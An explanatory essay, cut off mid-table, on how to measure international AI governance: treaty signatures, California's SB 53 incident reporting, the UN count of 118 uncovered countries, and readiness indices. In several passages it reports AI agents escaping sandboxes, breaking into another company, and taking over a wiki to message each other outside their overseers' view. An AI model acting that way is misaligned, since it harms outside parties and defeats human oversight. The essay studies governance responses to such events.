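# Measuring International AI Governance Coverage Without Counting Signatures

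## What there is to measure: agreements, rules, institutions and results

International AI governance consists of the agreements, laws, company promises and public bodies through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is a few years old. Governments issued their first joint declaration on the dangers of the most advanced models in 2023, and by late 2026 they had added a treaty, a European law, a network of testing bodies and two United Nations forums.

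The reach of these arrangements is usually reported as a number, such as how many countries have joined an agreement, how many AI policies a government has adopted, or how a country scores on an index of preparedness. In a much-quoted 2024 figure, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives. Such numbers are easy to collect and compare, but they do not show whether any public authority could find out that a company is building something dangerous, judge how dangerous it is, and make the company change course. This ability is called oversight capacity, and any serious measure of AI governance has to address what would show that public authorities have it.

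### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, but people draw the boundary in different ways. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold. Lawmakers tend to want a criterion that companies can check in advance. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train or run a model, counted in operations or in chips. The two definitions can cover different companies, so anyone measuring "frontier" governance has to state which one they are using.

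Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. In a typical test of hacking ability, evaluators put the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment with no internet access), give it a series of break-in tasks and record how many it completes. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Including development matters because harm can occur before a company releases anything. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena make this point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. They expect developers to be the first to use their own strongest models, sometimes with fewer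 safeguards than the public versions have.

Few organisations can build such models. Training one takes huge amounts of data, tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them and staff who are in high demand. The companies that can pay for this are nearly all in the United States or China, and several of the leading ones are in California, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls the epicentre of global AI innovation. A law that binds a handful of companies in California may therefore cover more of the danger than a declaration with a hundred signatories. Use is less concentrated than development, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

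### Agreements and bodies in late 2026

The best-known declaration is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which 28 countries and the European Union signed. Declarations record shared views and intentions, and no court or agency enforces them.

The main treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026. Signing signals an intention to join, but only ratifying makes a party bound. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page lists one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the article *Framework Convention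 on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore does not yet bind any of the 21 signatories.

A membership count doesn't show how each party will deal with private companies, which build most frontier models. The convention leaves that choice to each party, and the same database lists declarations about it from only three signatories. Norway will apply the convention's main duties to private actors, the EU will do so through its own AI law, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

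At the 2024 Seoul summit, frontier developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover safety assessments, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and release decisions. Unlike these commitments, regional law carries penalties. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and fines can reach 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Public testing bodies from several countries work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which runs joint tests of models and publishes shared methods.

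The OECD's *Policy Navigator*, an online catalogue of AI policies, describes two new United Nations forums. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together 40 experts to assess evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet to discuss policy, held its first session in July 2026. Neither is responsible for inspecting AI developers. Of all these international arrangements, only the EU's lets an authority fine developers.

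### Five kinds of evidence

A measure can draw on five kinds of evidence about these arrangements. The kinds differ in how directly they reflect oversight capacity and in how hard they are to collect.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | Where a measurer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A government or company has promised to do something | Declarations, signature lists, company statements |
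| Rule | The law obliges someone to do it | Statutes and regulations |
| Institution | A body exists whose task is to see that it happens | Budgets, staff lists, official websites |
| Activity | People are doing the work | Case files, inspection records, reports received |
| Result | Something in the world has changed because of the work | Harm prevented or contained, altered conduct by developers |

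Incident reporting in the United States shows how much the rows can differ. The country's commitment is general. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe convention, which has a chapter on managing the risks and impacts of AI, but it has not ratified the convention. The signature does not require any company to report anything.

The states of California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. In California a developer has 15 days to report, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke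 such behaviour, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A table of the world's AI laws that records only whether each one requires incident reporting would omit these details.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is the institution that receives these reports. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the reporting channel, which also accepts developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

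There is much less evidence of activity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into another company, Hugging Face. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. The lawmaker who chairs the responsible committee told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and none of the cases triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of what the public knows comes from what the companies chose to publish.

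Developers may still have filed confidential reports on other events, and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. Until then, a careful measurer would record the number of reports as "unknown" rather than zero.

A result would be, for example, that the authority learns of a danger it would otherwise have missed, warns other companies in time, or gets the developer to repair its safeguards. The reporting duty could not have produced any of these results in the breakouts of summer 2026, because it did not apply. Even a broader duty might fall short. Arnold and Llerena observe that the existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and that a report helps nobody if it stays in an agency with little authority to act. California's first response to the gap was to make more rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to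 develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety requirements. That may be the right response, but for now it adds only to the evidence of rules and not to the evidence of activity.

The EU is one step further along. The AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A separate article of the Act sets a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) keeps the two duties apart, and a count of reporting rules should too. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025 and has received at least one report. OpenAI filed it after its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to pass messages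 to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report came in, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, the only standard in the duty. As for results, Stanciuc reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins.

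Countries show the same gap between what exists on paper and what happens. The World Internet Conference rated 24 of them using public information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable laws and policies, and more than half had coordination between agencies and a dedicated regulator. Only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That means at least 13 countries had the laws and about six had the reporting arrangements, so roughly seven or more had the laws without the reporting. The true picture is probably worse, because a rating based on public documents counts an arrangement whether or not anyone has used it.

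### Indicators, proxies and validity

An indicator is a number or rating that stands for some feature of the world. When nobody can observe that feature directly, the indicator is a proxy, something observable that people hope will change along with the feature. Validity is the degree to which an indicator tracks what it is named for. Every measure of oversight capacity relies on proxies because nobody can observe that capacity directly, and even an accurately measured proxy may not be valid.

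The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and sorts them automatically. It is a fair measure of how often the press writes about AI incidents. The monitor's monthly totals rise in a chart by the World Internet Conference, which notes that media coverage, reporting biases and changes in the collection method all affect the figures, so incidents may not have grown at the same rate as records.

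Official reports have a similar weakness. The number of reports an authority receives, *R*, is the number of incidents that happen, *N*, multiplied by the share that developers report, *p*:

*R* = *N* × *p*

Suppose that a country has 40 serious incidents in one year and developers report 25% of them, so the authority receives 10 reports. The next year there are 30 incidents and developers report 80%, so it receives 24. Reports have risen by 140% while incidents have fallen by a quarter, and a reader who treats reports as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that matters got worse. The authority would also have received 24 reports if there had been 80 incidents and developers had reported 30% of them, so the number of reports alone doesn't show whether incidents rose or fell.

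The count alone cannot distinguish these cases. That requires an estimate of *N* that does not come from the developers, and victims are one source. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. With enough independent disclosures like this one, a measurer can calculate what share of the known incidents also reached the authority through its own channel, and how quickly. That share is a much better proxy for the authority's ability to find out about incidents than the raw number of reports.

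Counts of policies raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 governance documents by the risks, actors and sectors they address, because the number of documents does not show what each one covers. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) makes a related argument for a common taxonomy of AI regulation, since the field includes soft law, meaning guidelines and other texts without legal force. A total that counts a guideline and a statute as one policy each is hard to interpret.

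SB 53 shows why valid measures are needed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and co-authors (2026), describes how the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. Published safety frameworks are evidence of the companies' part in this arrangement. Evidence of public verification would have to be something else, such as a danger that officials discovered without the company's help, a test in which their judgement differed from the developer's and proved right, or a release that a company delayed because officials told it to.

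## Choosing the denominator: the count of 118 countries

Coverage is the share of a stated whole that is subject to a given kind of governance. The whole can be the world's countries, its people, its frontier developers or the models they release, and anyone measuring coverage has to choose one before counting. The UN figure of 118 countries depends heavily on that choice. It also depends on which agreements the UN's experts sampled and what they counted as belonging to one.

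The figure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group formed in October 2023. The experts checked the UN's 193 member states against seven initiatives:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Ministerial Declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts (2022)
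- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all seven. The 118 countries that were party to none included 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Eastern Europe had one such country out of 23, and the group of Western European and other states had none out of 29.

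That leaves 68 countries in between, 21 of which were party to only one initiative. The number left out would rise from 118 to 139 if a country had to join two initiatives to count as involved, and to 162 if it had to join three.

### What counted as being party

In treaty law, a party is a state that a treaty binds. The experts used the word more loosely, for any country that had endorsed the relevant text. Six of the seven entries are non-binding principles, declarations or statements. The seventh is the Council of Europe's negotiation of a convention. The first states signed that convention in September 2024, the month the UN report came out, so countries apparently counted as parties if they had taken part in the drafting.

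The experts did not treat a country as involved just because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, France, Germany and Italy had not signed the convention themselves by June 2026, and they take part only through the EU. Requiring signature of the convention would reduce the number of countries that were party to everything from seven to four, and requiring ratification would reduce it to zero, because only the EU has ratified.

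The rule about regional bodies also affects the bottom of the ranking. All 54 African members of the UN belong to the African Union. If the experts had counted the African Union's endorsement of a text as its members' own, a single endorsement would have removed 48 countries from the list, leaving 70.

Including three texts that the experts left out would change the count most: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI and the other on building countries' capacity to use it. The experts sampled only non-UN initiatives that span several regions. They acknowledged that the UN's own texts were exceptions to their finding that no initiative is truly global.

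Leaving out texts from bodies that admit every country makes sense for the experts' purpose, since membership in those bodies can't show who is excluded elsewhere, but the count of 118 depends on that choice. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on safe AI unanimously. If a signature on a ministerial declaration counts as endorsement, a unanimous resolution probably should too. Adding that one text would reduce the count from 118 to zero, because each of those countries would then be party to one initiative out of eight. Adding UNESCO's recommendation instead would also reduce the count to zero, because the few UN members outside UNESCO at the time, such as the United States, were already in other initiatives.

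People tend to omit these conditions when they repeat the number. Lennon, in *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*, an article for the UN's own news service, wrote that 118 countries were not parties to "any of the significant" international initiatives of recent years. Lennon thus described a sample of seven initiatives as all the significant ones and did not mention that the count excluded UN texts.

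### Representation as an aim of its own

The experts wanted to measure representation, meaning who takes part in making the rules, and a count of countries is a reasonable way to do that. Their main argument is that AI affects everyone, so in fairness more people should have a say in how governments and companies handle it.

The choice of participants also shapes the agenda. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that major initiatives had paid little attention to some topics that certain regions prioritise, including the governance of training data, access to computing power, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict.

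The experts also argued that governance has to be global to work, because otherwise countries may compete by lowering their standards, and nobody can respond properly to incidents that cross borders. But a count of countries is weak evidence of effectiveness, since a few well-placed governments might prevent more harm than a hundred others. The argument from fairness does not depend on effectiveness, because a country whose citizens live with the effects of AI has a claim to be heard even if its participation makes no model safer.

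After a draft of the UN report leaked in July 2024, Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected to the count. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly*, Kerry (2024) saw nothing ominous in the G7's early lead. He argued that AI had advanced the most in those countries, so they had the most pressing need to act, and that they had the power and resources to do it. Small groups of like-minded countries, in his view, had also moved faster than a body of 193 members with very different interests could.

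Kerry also thought the count understated participation. The G7 invites African leaders to its summits, and countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda take part in one or more of the newer groupings. One of these groupings, the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, had 53 member nations by May 2024 and was not in the UN sample.

The final report partly agrees, calling selectivity understandable at an early stage but saying that representation matters more as governance matures. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Lennon on behalf of the countries left out that "AI's impact is global, but its governance is not." An invitation to a G7 summit is also a weak form of participation, because guests do not decide what the members adopt. Kerry explains well why the powerful countries moved first, but that does not show that the others agreed to the rules or got their concerns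 onto the agenda.

His argument also has a gap if the case for small groups is that they contain the countries that matter most for AI. The G7 does not include China, which is one of the two most important and is home to several leading developers, though China did sign the Bletchley Declaration.

The UN has since dealt with part of the complaint. In August 2025 the General Assembly unanimously set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 members have a seat in it, so representation is now complete if it is measured by access to a forum. The Dialogue has no power to inspect developers, so oversight capacity did not change. Anyone measuring both should report them separately.

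### Other denominators

A measurer can write coverage as a weighted fraction. Each unit in the whole gets a weight *w*, and then:

*coverage* = (sum of *w* over the members) ÷ (sum of *w* over the whole)

Weighting every country equally gives the share of countries covered, and weighting each by population gives the share of people covered. The units can also be companies or models instead of countries.

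Weighting countries by population can reverse the finding that most are outside the initiatives. The 75 countries that were party to at least one of the UN's seven initiatives make up 39% of UN members, but they include the 19 countries of the G20, which hold about 58% of the world's people according to UN population estimates for 2024. The other 118 countries therefore hold at most about 42%, so most people lived in a country that was party to at least one initiative.

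A small denominator can also make coverage look high. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries and warns against drawing conclusions about countries outside that sample. It found that most of the 24 are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, which means at least 13 countries, or 7% of UN members. The other 169 members were not assessed, so they may or may not be well prepared.

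The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a useful example because both governments and companies signed it. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing on 9 November 2026. Its membership count depends on the list used. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that the declaration is still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Both pages give 9 November as the date of signature. Anyone who cites a count should therefore name the list and the date they checked it.

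The table uses the Dutch list and an illustrative group of eight frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The numbers of models are invented to show the calculation.

| Whole | Inside the Paris Call | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| UN member states | 9 of 193 | 5% |
| World population | about 340 million of 8.2 billion | 4% |
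| Frontier developers, by the company's own signature | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Frontier developers, by their home government's signature | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Frontier models released in a year (invented numbers) | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The two rows for developers differ because OpenAI and Anthropic signed but the US government did not. The zero probably matters more for oversight capacity, because a company's home government usually has the strongest legal hold over it, and none of the eight developers' home governments has joined. Google is a partial exception, since its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is headquartered in London and Britain is on the Dutch list.

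The list of developers matters as much as the list of members. Coverage by company signature would be 67% if the list included only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 40% if it included the original eight plus Microsoft and Mistral, which both signed.

Counting models gives more weight to a company that releases many small updates than to one that releases a single powerful system. It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. For questions about oversight, developers are usually the better unit, as long as the measurer publishes the list so that others can repeat the count.

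### What the 2026 agreements ask, and who checks

The significance of a signature also depends on what the agreement requires, so a measurer should record, for each one, what a member must do and who checks that it does. This record would not show whether joining changes anyone's behaviour.

Developers that signed the Paris Call commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but this doesn't require anyone to report anything. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

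The signatories commit to complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to oversight by those authorities. The declaration creates no inspectorate of its own. The obvious national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is American, but the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta and China had not signed either, that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

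The published versions even differ on verification. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Élysée, the French president's office, lists it among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version. The same sentence in the Canadian version covers transparency, incident reporting and risk management but omits the word "verification".

The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, has many more member states. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed the organization, and none had formally announced before then that it would join (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish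 global AI co-operation body*). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Togo, Sudan and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).

The resulting 37 countries are 19% of UN members. Those named in these reports and Chinese state media, including China, alone have about a third of the world's population, compared with 4% for the Paris Call. The organisation has at least 13 African signatories. Only six African countries were party to any of the UN's seven initiatives, so at least seven of the 13 must be among the 118 countries that were party to none.

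That is a gain in representation, but there is little sign yet of duties. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no obligation to test models or report incidents, and names no one to check compliance. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article from SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August. Three of the eight developers in the worked example are Chinese, so the organisation could become important for oversight. For now, a measurer should record its duties and checks as "not yet known".

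The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories, 20 of which are states, or 10% of UN members. If the EU's signature counts for its 27 member countries, the share is 24%. Georgia has signed both this convention and the Shanghai agreement, so the signatories are not split entirely into rival groups.

According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, the convention covers the public sector's use of AI, including work that companies do on its behalf, but lets each state decide how to handle other companies and exempts national security. Its cooperation and oversight mechanisms cannot begin until it takes effect. The convention appears to reach five of the eight developers if the American signature counts, but none through their home government if only ratification counts. The EU does apply its own AI Act to models that they sell in the EU.

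On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

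The accord involves one government, so it covers 0.5% of UN members, the lowest share of the four agreements. But five of the six companies are on the list of eight developers, so it covers 63% of those developers by the companies' own agreement, compared with 25% for the Paris Call. Auditors hired by the companies will do the checking.

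## Checking readiness indices and policy counts

Readiness indices score how prepared countries are to use or govern AI. Like policy counts, they describe what countries have domestically, such as strategies, laws, data centres and public bodies, whereas membership counts show what governments have signed. Most of what goes into readiness indices and policy counts has little to do with whether a public authority could stop a dangerous model, though both seem closer to oversight capacity than signatures are.

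### How an index turns facts into a rank

The Government AI Readiness Index 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) is the current edition of a widely used index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. It ranks 195 countries by their governments' capacity to use AI to benefit the public. It groups 69 indicators into 14 dimensions, which make up six pillars.

Indicators come in different units, so anyone building an index first has to put them on a common scale. A common formula is

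*score* = 100 × (*x* − *lowest*) ÷ (*highest* − *lowest*)

where *x* is the country's own figure and the other two terms are the lowest and highest figures of any country. Suppose that the best-equipped country has 50 large data centres and the worst-equipped has none. A country with 10 then scores 20. If the leader builds 50 more, that country's score falls to 10, although it has lost nothing. A yes-or-no indicator, such as whether the government has an AI strategy, simply becomes 100 or 0.

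Each pillar's score is the average of its scaled indicators, and the total is a weighted average of the pillar scores. The totals that Oxford Insights publishes are consistent with the weights in this table, which shows the calculation for the United States, the top-ranked country.

| Pillar | Weight | US score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.50 | 9.25 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 91.77 | 22.94 |
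| Governance | 15% | 82.50 | 12.38 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 92.87 | 13.93 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 88.16 | 22.04 |
| Resilience | 10% | 78.28 | 7.83 |
| Total | 100% | | 88.37 (published: 88.36) |

Half the total score comes from two pillars, "AI infrastructure" and "development and diffusion", which cover computing power, data, skilled people and the AI industry. The weights matter most where countries' scores are close. If all six pillars counted equally, Denmark would rise from 11th to 5th and China would fall from 8th to 12th.

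The policy capacity pillar covers a government's vision for AI, the resources behind it and its international cooperation. Egypt and Serbia score 100 on it, the same as Australia and the United Kingdom and higher than the United States. At least eleven countries, including Fiji and Venezuela, score exactly 15.5. Scores tend to bunch like this when they come from a short checklist, and two governments that meet the same criteria may differ greatly in what they can do.

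A country's rank can also differ between versions of the same edition. Oxford Insights first released the 2025 edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and ranks, and replaced it in January 2026. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported that the Philippines ranked 49th, which the correction changed to 43rd. The corrected list places South Korea 5th and China 8th, which contradicts the Asia Business Daily headline *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China*.

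Comparisons between years are even less reliable. The 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, and assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. China ranked 23rd in that edition and 8th in the next. Some of the rise may be real, and Iida and colleagues think China's rank still understates its capabilities because outsiders can see little of what its government does. But the only way to tell how much of the 15-place rise came from the new method is to score both years the same way.

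### What the indices cover, and where frontier models come in

The other large indices have different aims. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index assesses whether an economy can adapt to AI, so it draws on digital infrastructure, skills, labour-market policy, innovation and regulation. The AGILE Index rates the state of AI governance in 40 countries with 43 indicators. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI uses human rights as its standard and covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also includes evidence about implementation and civil society's role. The 2025 Global Index for AI Safety, an offshoot of the AGILE project, comes closest to covering dangerous models, since it rates countries' readiness for AI safety. The OECD (2026) has added an index that tracks how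 countries implement its AI Recommendation.

The names of these indices can be misleading. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists both the Oxford and IMF indices under AI development and adoption, not governance. A high score on either mainly indicates that a country is well placed to use AI.

The resilience pillar is the part of the Oxford index closest to the oversight of frontier models. It covers how governments manage the social, economic and environmental effects of AI and monitor new risks to national safety and security. Iida and colleagues also note which countries have an AI safety institute or belong to the international network of such institutes. Kenya, the only member they list from sub-Saharan Africa, ranks 18th in the world for resilience, above Canada and the Netherlands. Membership of the network is evidence that an institution exists,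 but not that it has the staff, computing power and access to test a frontier model.

Resilience also counts for only a tenth of the total. If the United States scored zero on resilience, its total would fall from 88.4 to 80.5, and it would still rank second, just behind France. A country could therefore have no means of monitoring AI risks and still stay near the top of the ranking.

### How far the indices agree

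Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the published scores of seven indices. He put the scores on a common scale and calculated the correlation between each pair of indices across the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both scores rise together, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means that countries with high scores on one index tend to have low scores on the other.

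He started with five indices: Oxford's, the IMF's, Stanford University's AI vibrancy ranking, the media company Tortoise's AI capacity ranking, and the OECD's Going Digital indicators, which cover digital technology in general. Their average correlation was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 after he added the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, although in his appendix he attributes the drop to AGILE alone. He reports these correlations as 47% and 33%, but the share of the variation in one score that another accounts for is the square of the correlation, or about 22% and 11%.

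The averages hide very large differences between pairs of indices and between countries. Oxford's and the IMF's indices correlate at 0.93, while the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's ranking correlate at −0.44. The United States ranks between 1st and 5th in every index, but India's ranks differ by up to 61 places, China's by up to 31 and Estonia's by up to 30.

Levy Yeyati gives five explanations:

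- The indices rest on different definitions, and some are about building AI while others are about using it or coping with it.
- They measure what is easy to measure, and so miss informal innovation and work documented in languages other than English.
- They lag behind the technology, and they combine data from different years.
- They apply one yardstick to rich and poor countries.
- They contain political judgements about what kind of AI future is desirable, and governments respond to those judgements.

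As Levy Yeyati warns, the indices disagree partly because they rank different sets of countries, so his figures don't prove that every index is wrong. India's ranks differ by 61 places, from 4th of 36 countries in Stanford's list to 65th of 191 in the IMF's. But India is ahead of 91% of the other countries on Stanford's list and 66% on the IMF's, which is a much less dramatic gap. The AGILE Index's ranking of India, 34th out of 40, is harder to explain this way. Its list is about as long as Stanford's, so the difference between 4th and 34th probably comes mostly from what the two indices measure.

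Small samples of similar countries also lower correlations by themselves. If two indices correlate at *r* across the whole world, and the scores on one of them vary only *u* times as much within a smaller group, the correlation inside that group will be roughly

*r′* = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.80 and *u* = 0.5, *r′* is about 0.55. The correlation is lower because the smaller group leaves out large differences, such as the one between Denmark and Chad, on which almost any two indices would agree, not because either index has become less accurate. Stanford's 36 countries include none from Latin America, so its correlations with the global indices are probably lowered in the same way.

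Indices also correlate less when they have different aims, as they should. A country can publish a great deal of AI research and do little to protect people's rights, so an index of research and an index of rights should score it differently. Low correlation is a bigger problem when two indices are meant to measure the same thing. Levy Yeyati compared the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research, and found an average correlation of only 58%.

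His figures for governance are the most relevant to oversight. Oxford's score for governance and ethics and the IMF's for regulation and ethics correlate at 0.85. But within the AGILE Index, the scores for having governance instruments and for governance effectiveness correlate at only 0.29. With 40 countries, that correlation is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderately strong one, so it is weak evidence that rules and results are only loosely related. Still, a measurer can't assume that one score can substitute for the other.

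The same caution applies to high agreement. Oxford's and the IMF's indices agree at 0.93, perhaps partly because rich countries do well on both. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and location in Latin America or the Caribbean together account for 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% in the IMF's.

### Whether governments "invest for the index"

Levy Yeyati's most serious charge is that governments "invest for the index", paying for whatever raises their score instead of what their citizens need. His best evidence is a 2024 Saudi strategy whose stated goal is to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. (Saudi Arabia is 15th in the corrected Oxford list.) He also mentions Latin American governments that publish strategies in English, sometimes with hardly any budget for them, to become more visible, but he calls this evidence anecdotal.

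Governments have an incentive to raise their policy scores. Albania, which announced in August 2025 that it would publish its first AI strategy, ranks 85th in the Oxford index and scores 23 for policy capacity. If that score rose to 92.5, Chile's level, and nothing else changed, Albania would move up to 72nd. Oxford Insights also invites governments to send in evidence of their work for the next edition, which gives them a reason to document it well.

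Still, a government that sets a target for its rank may also be building something useful, and none of these examples shows what it would have done without the index. The Inter-American Development Bank's edition of the study, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), is more cautious. It lists "misalignment with systemic transformation" among the problems instead of "political distortions", and concludes only that the problems might encourage such behaviour.

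### A test from public health

A stronger test of an index is whether it predicts results. Researchers cannot yet run this test well for AI because countries have no comparable records of the harm AI causes, but they have run it for epidemics. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which rated how well 195 countries had prepared for an outbreak. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Covid-19 appeared within months, and both countries had high death rates.

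The early studies found that the index had failed. Abbey and colleagues (2020), in *PLOS ONE*, compared its ranking of 36 OECD countries with their performance in the first months of the pandemic and concluded that the index was not predictive. Aitken and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Infection*, found that it predicted the burden of Covid-19 in the wrong direction, since countries with better scores had more cases and deaths.

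Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, tested the Global Health Security Index alongside the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, in which countries and outside experts assess preparedness together. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82. After adjustment for other factors, neither significantly predicted deaths per million up to July 2020, but the share of people aged 65 and over did. A close correlation between two indices therefore doesn't show that either one predicts outcomes.

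Recorded deaths are a poor measure of how well a country coped with Covid-19. The disease killed mostly old people, and rich countries have older populations. Rich countries also test more and register more of their deaths.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | High | Low |
| Recorded Covid-19 deaths per million | 1,800 | 450 |
| Excess deaths per million | 2,000 | 1,500 |
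| Deaths per million expected from the ages of its people | 2,500 | 750 |
| Excess deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

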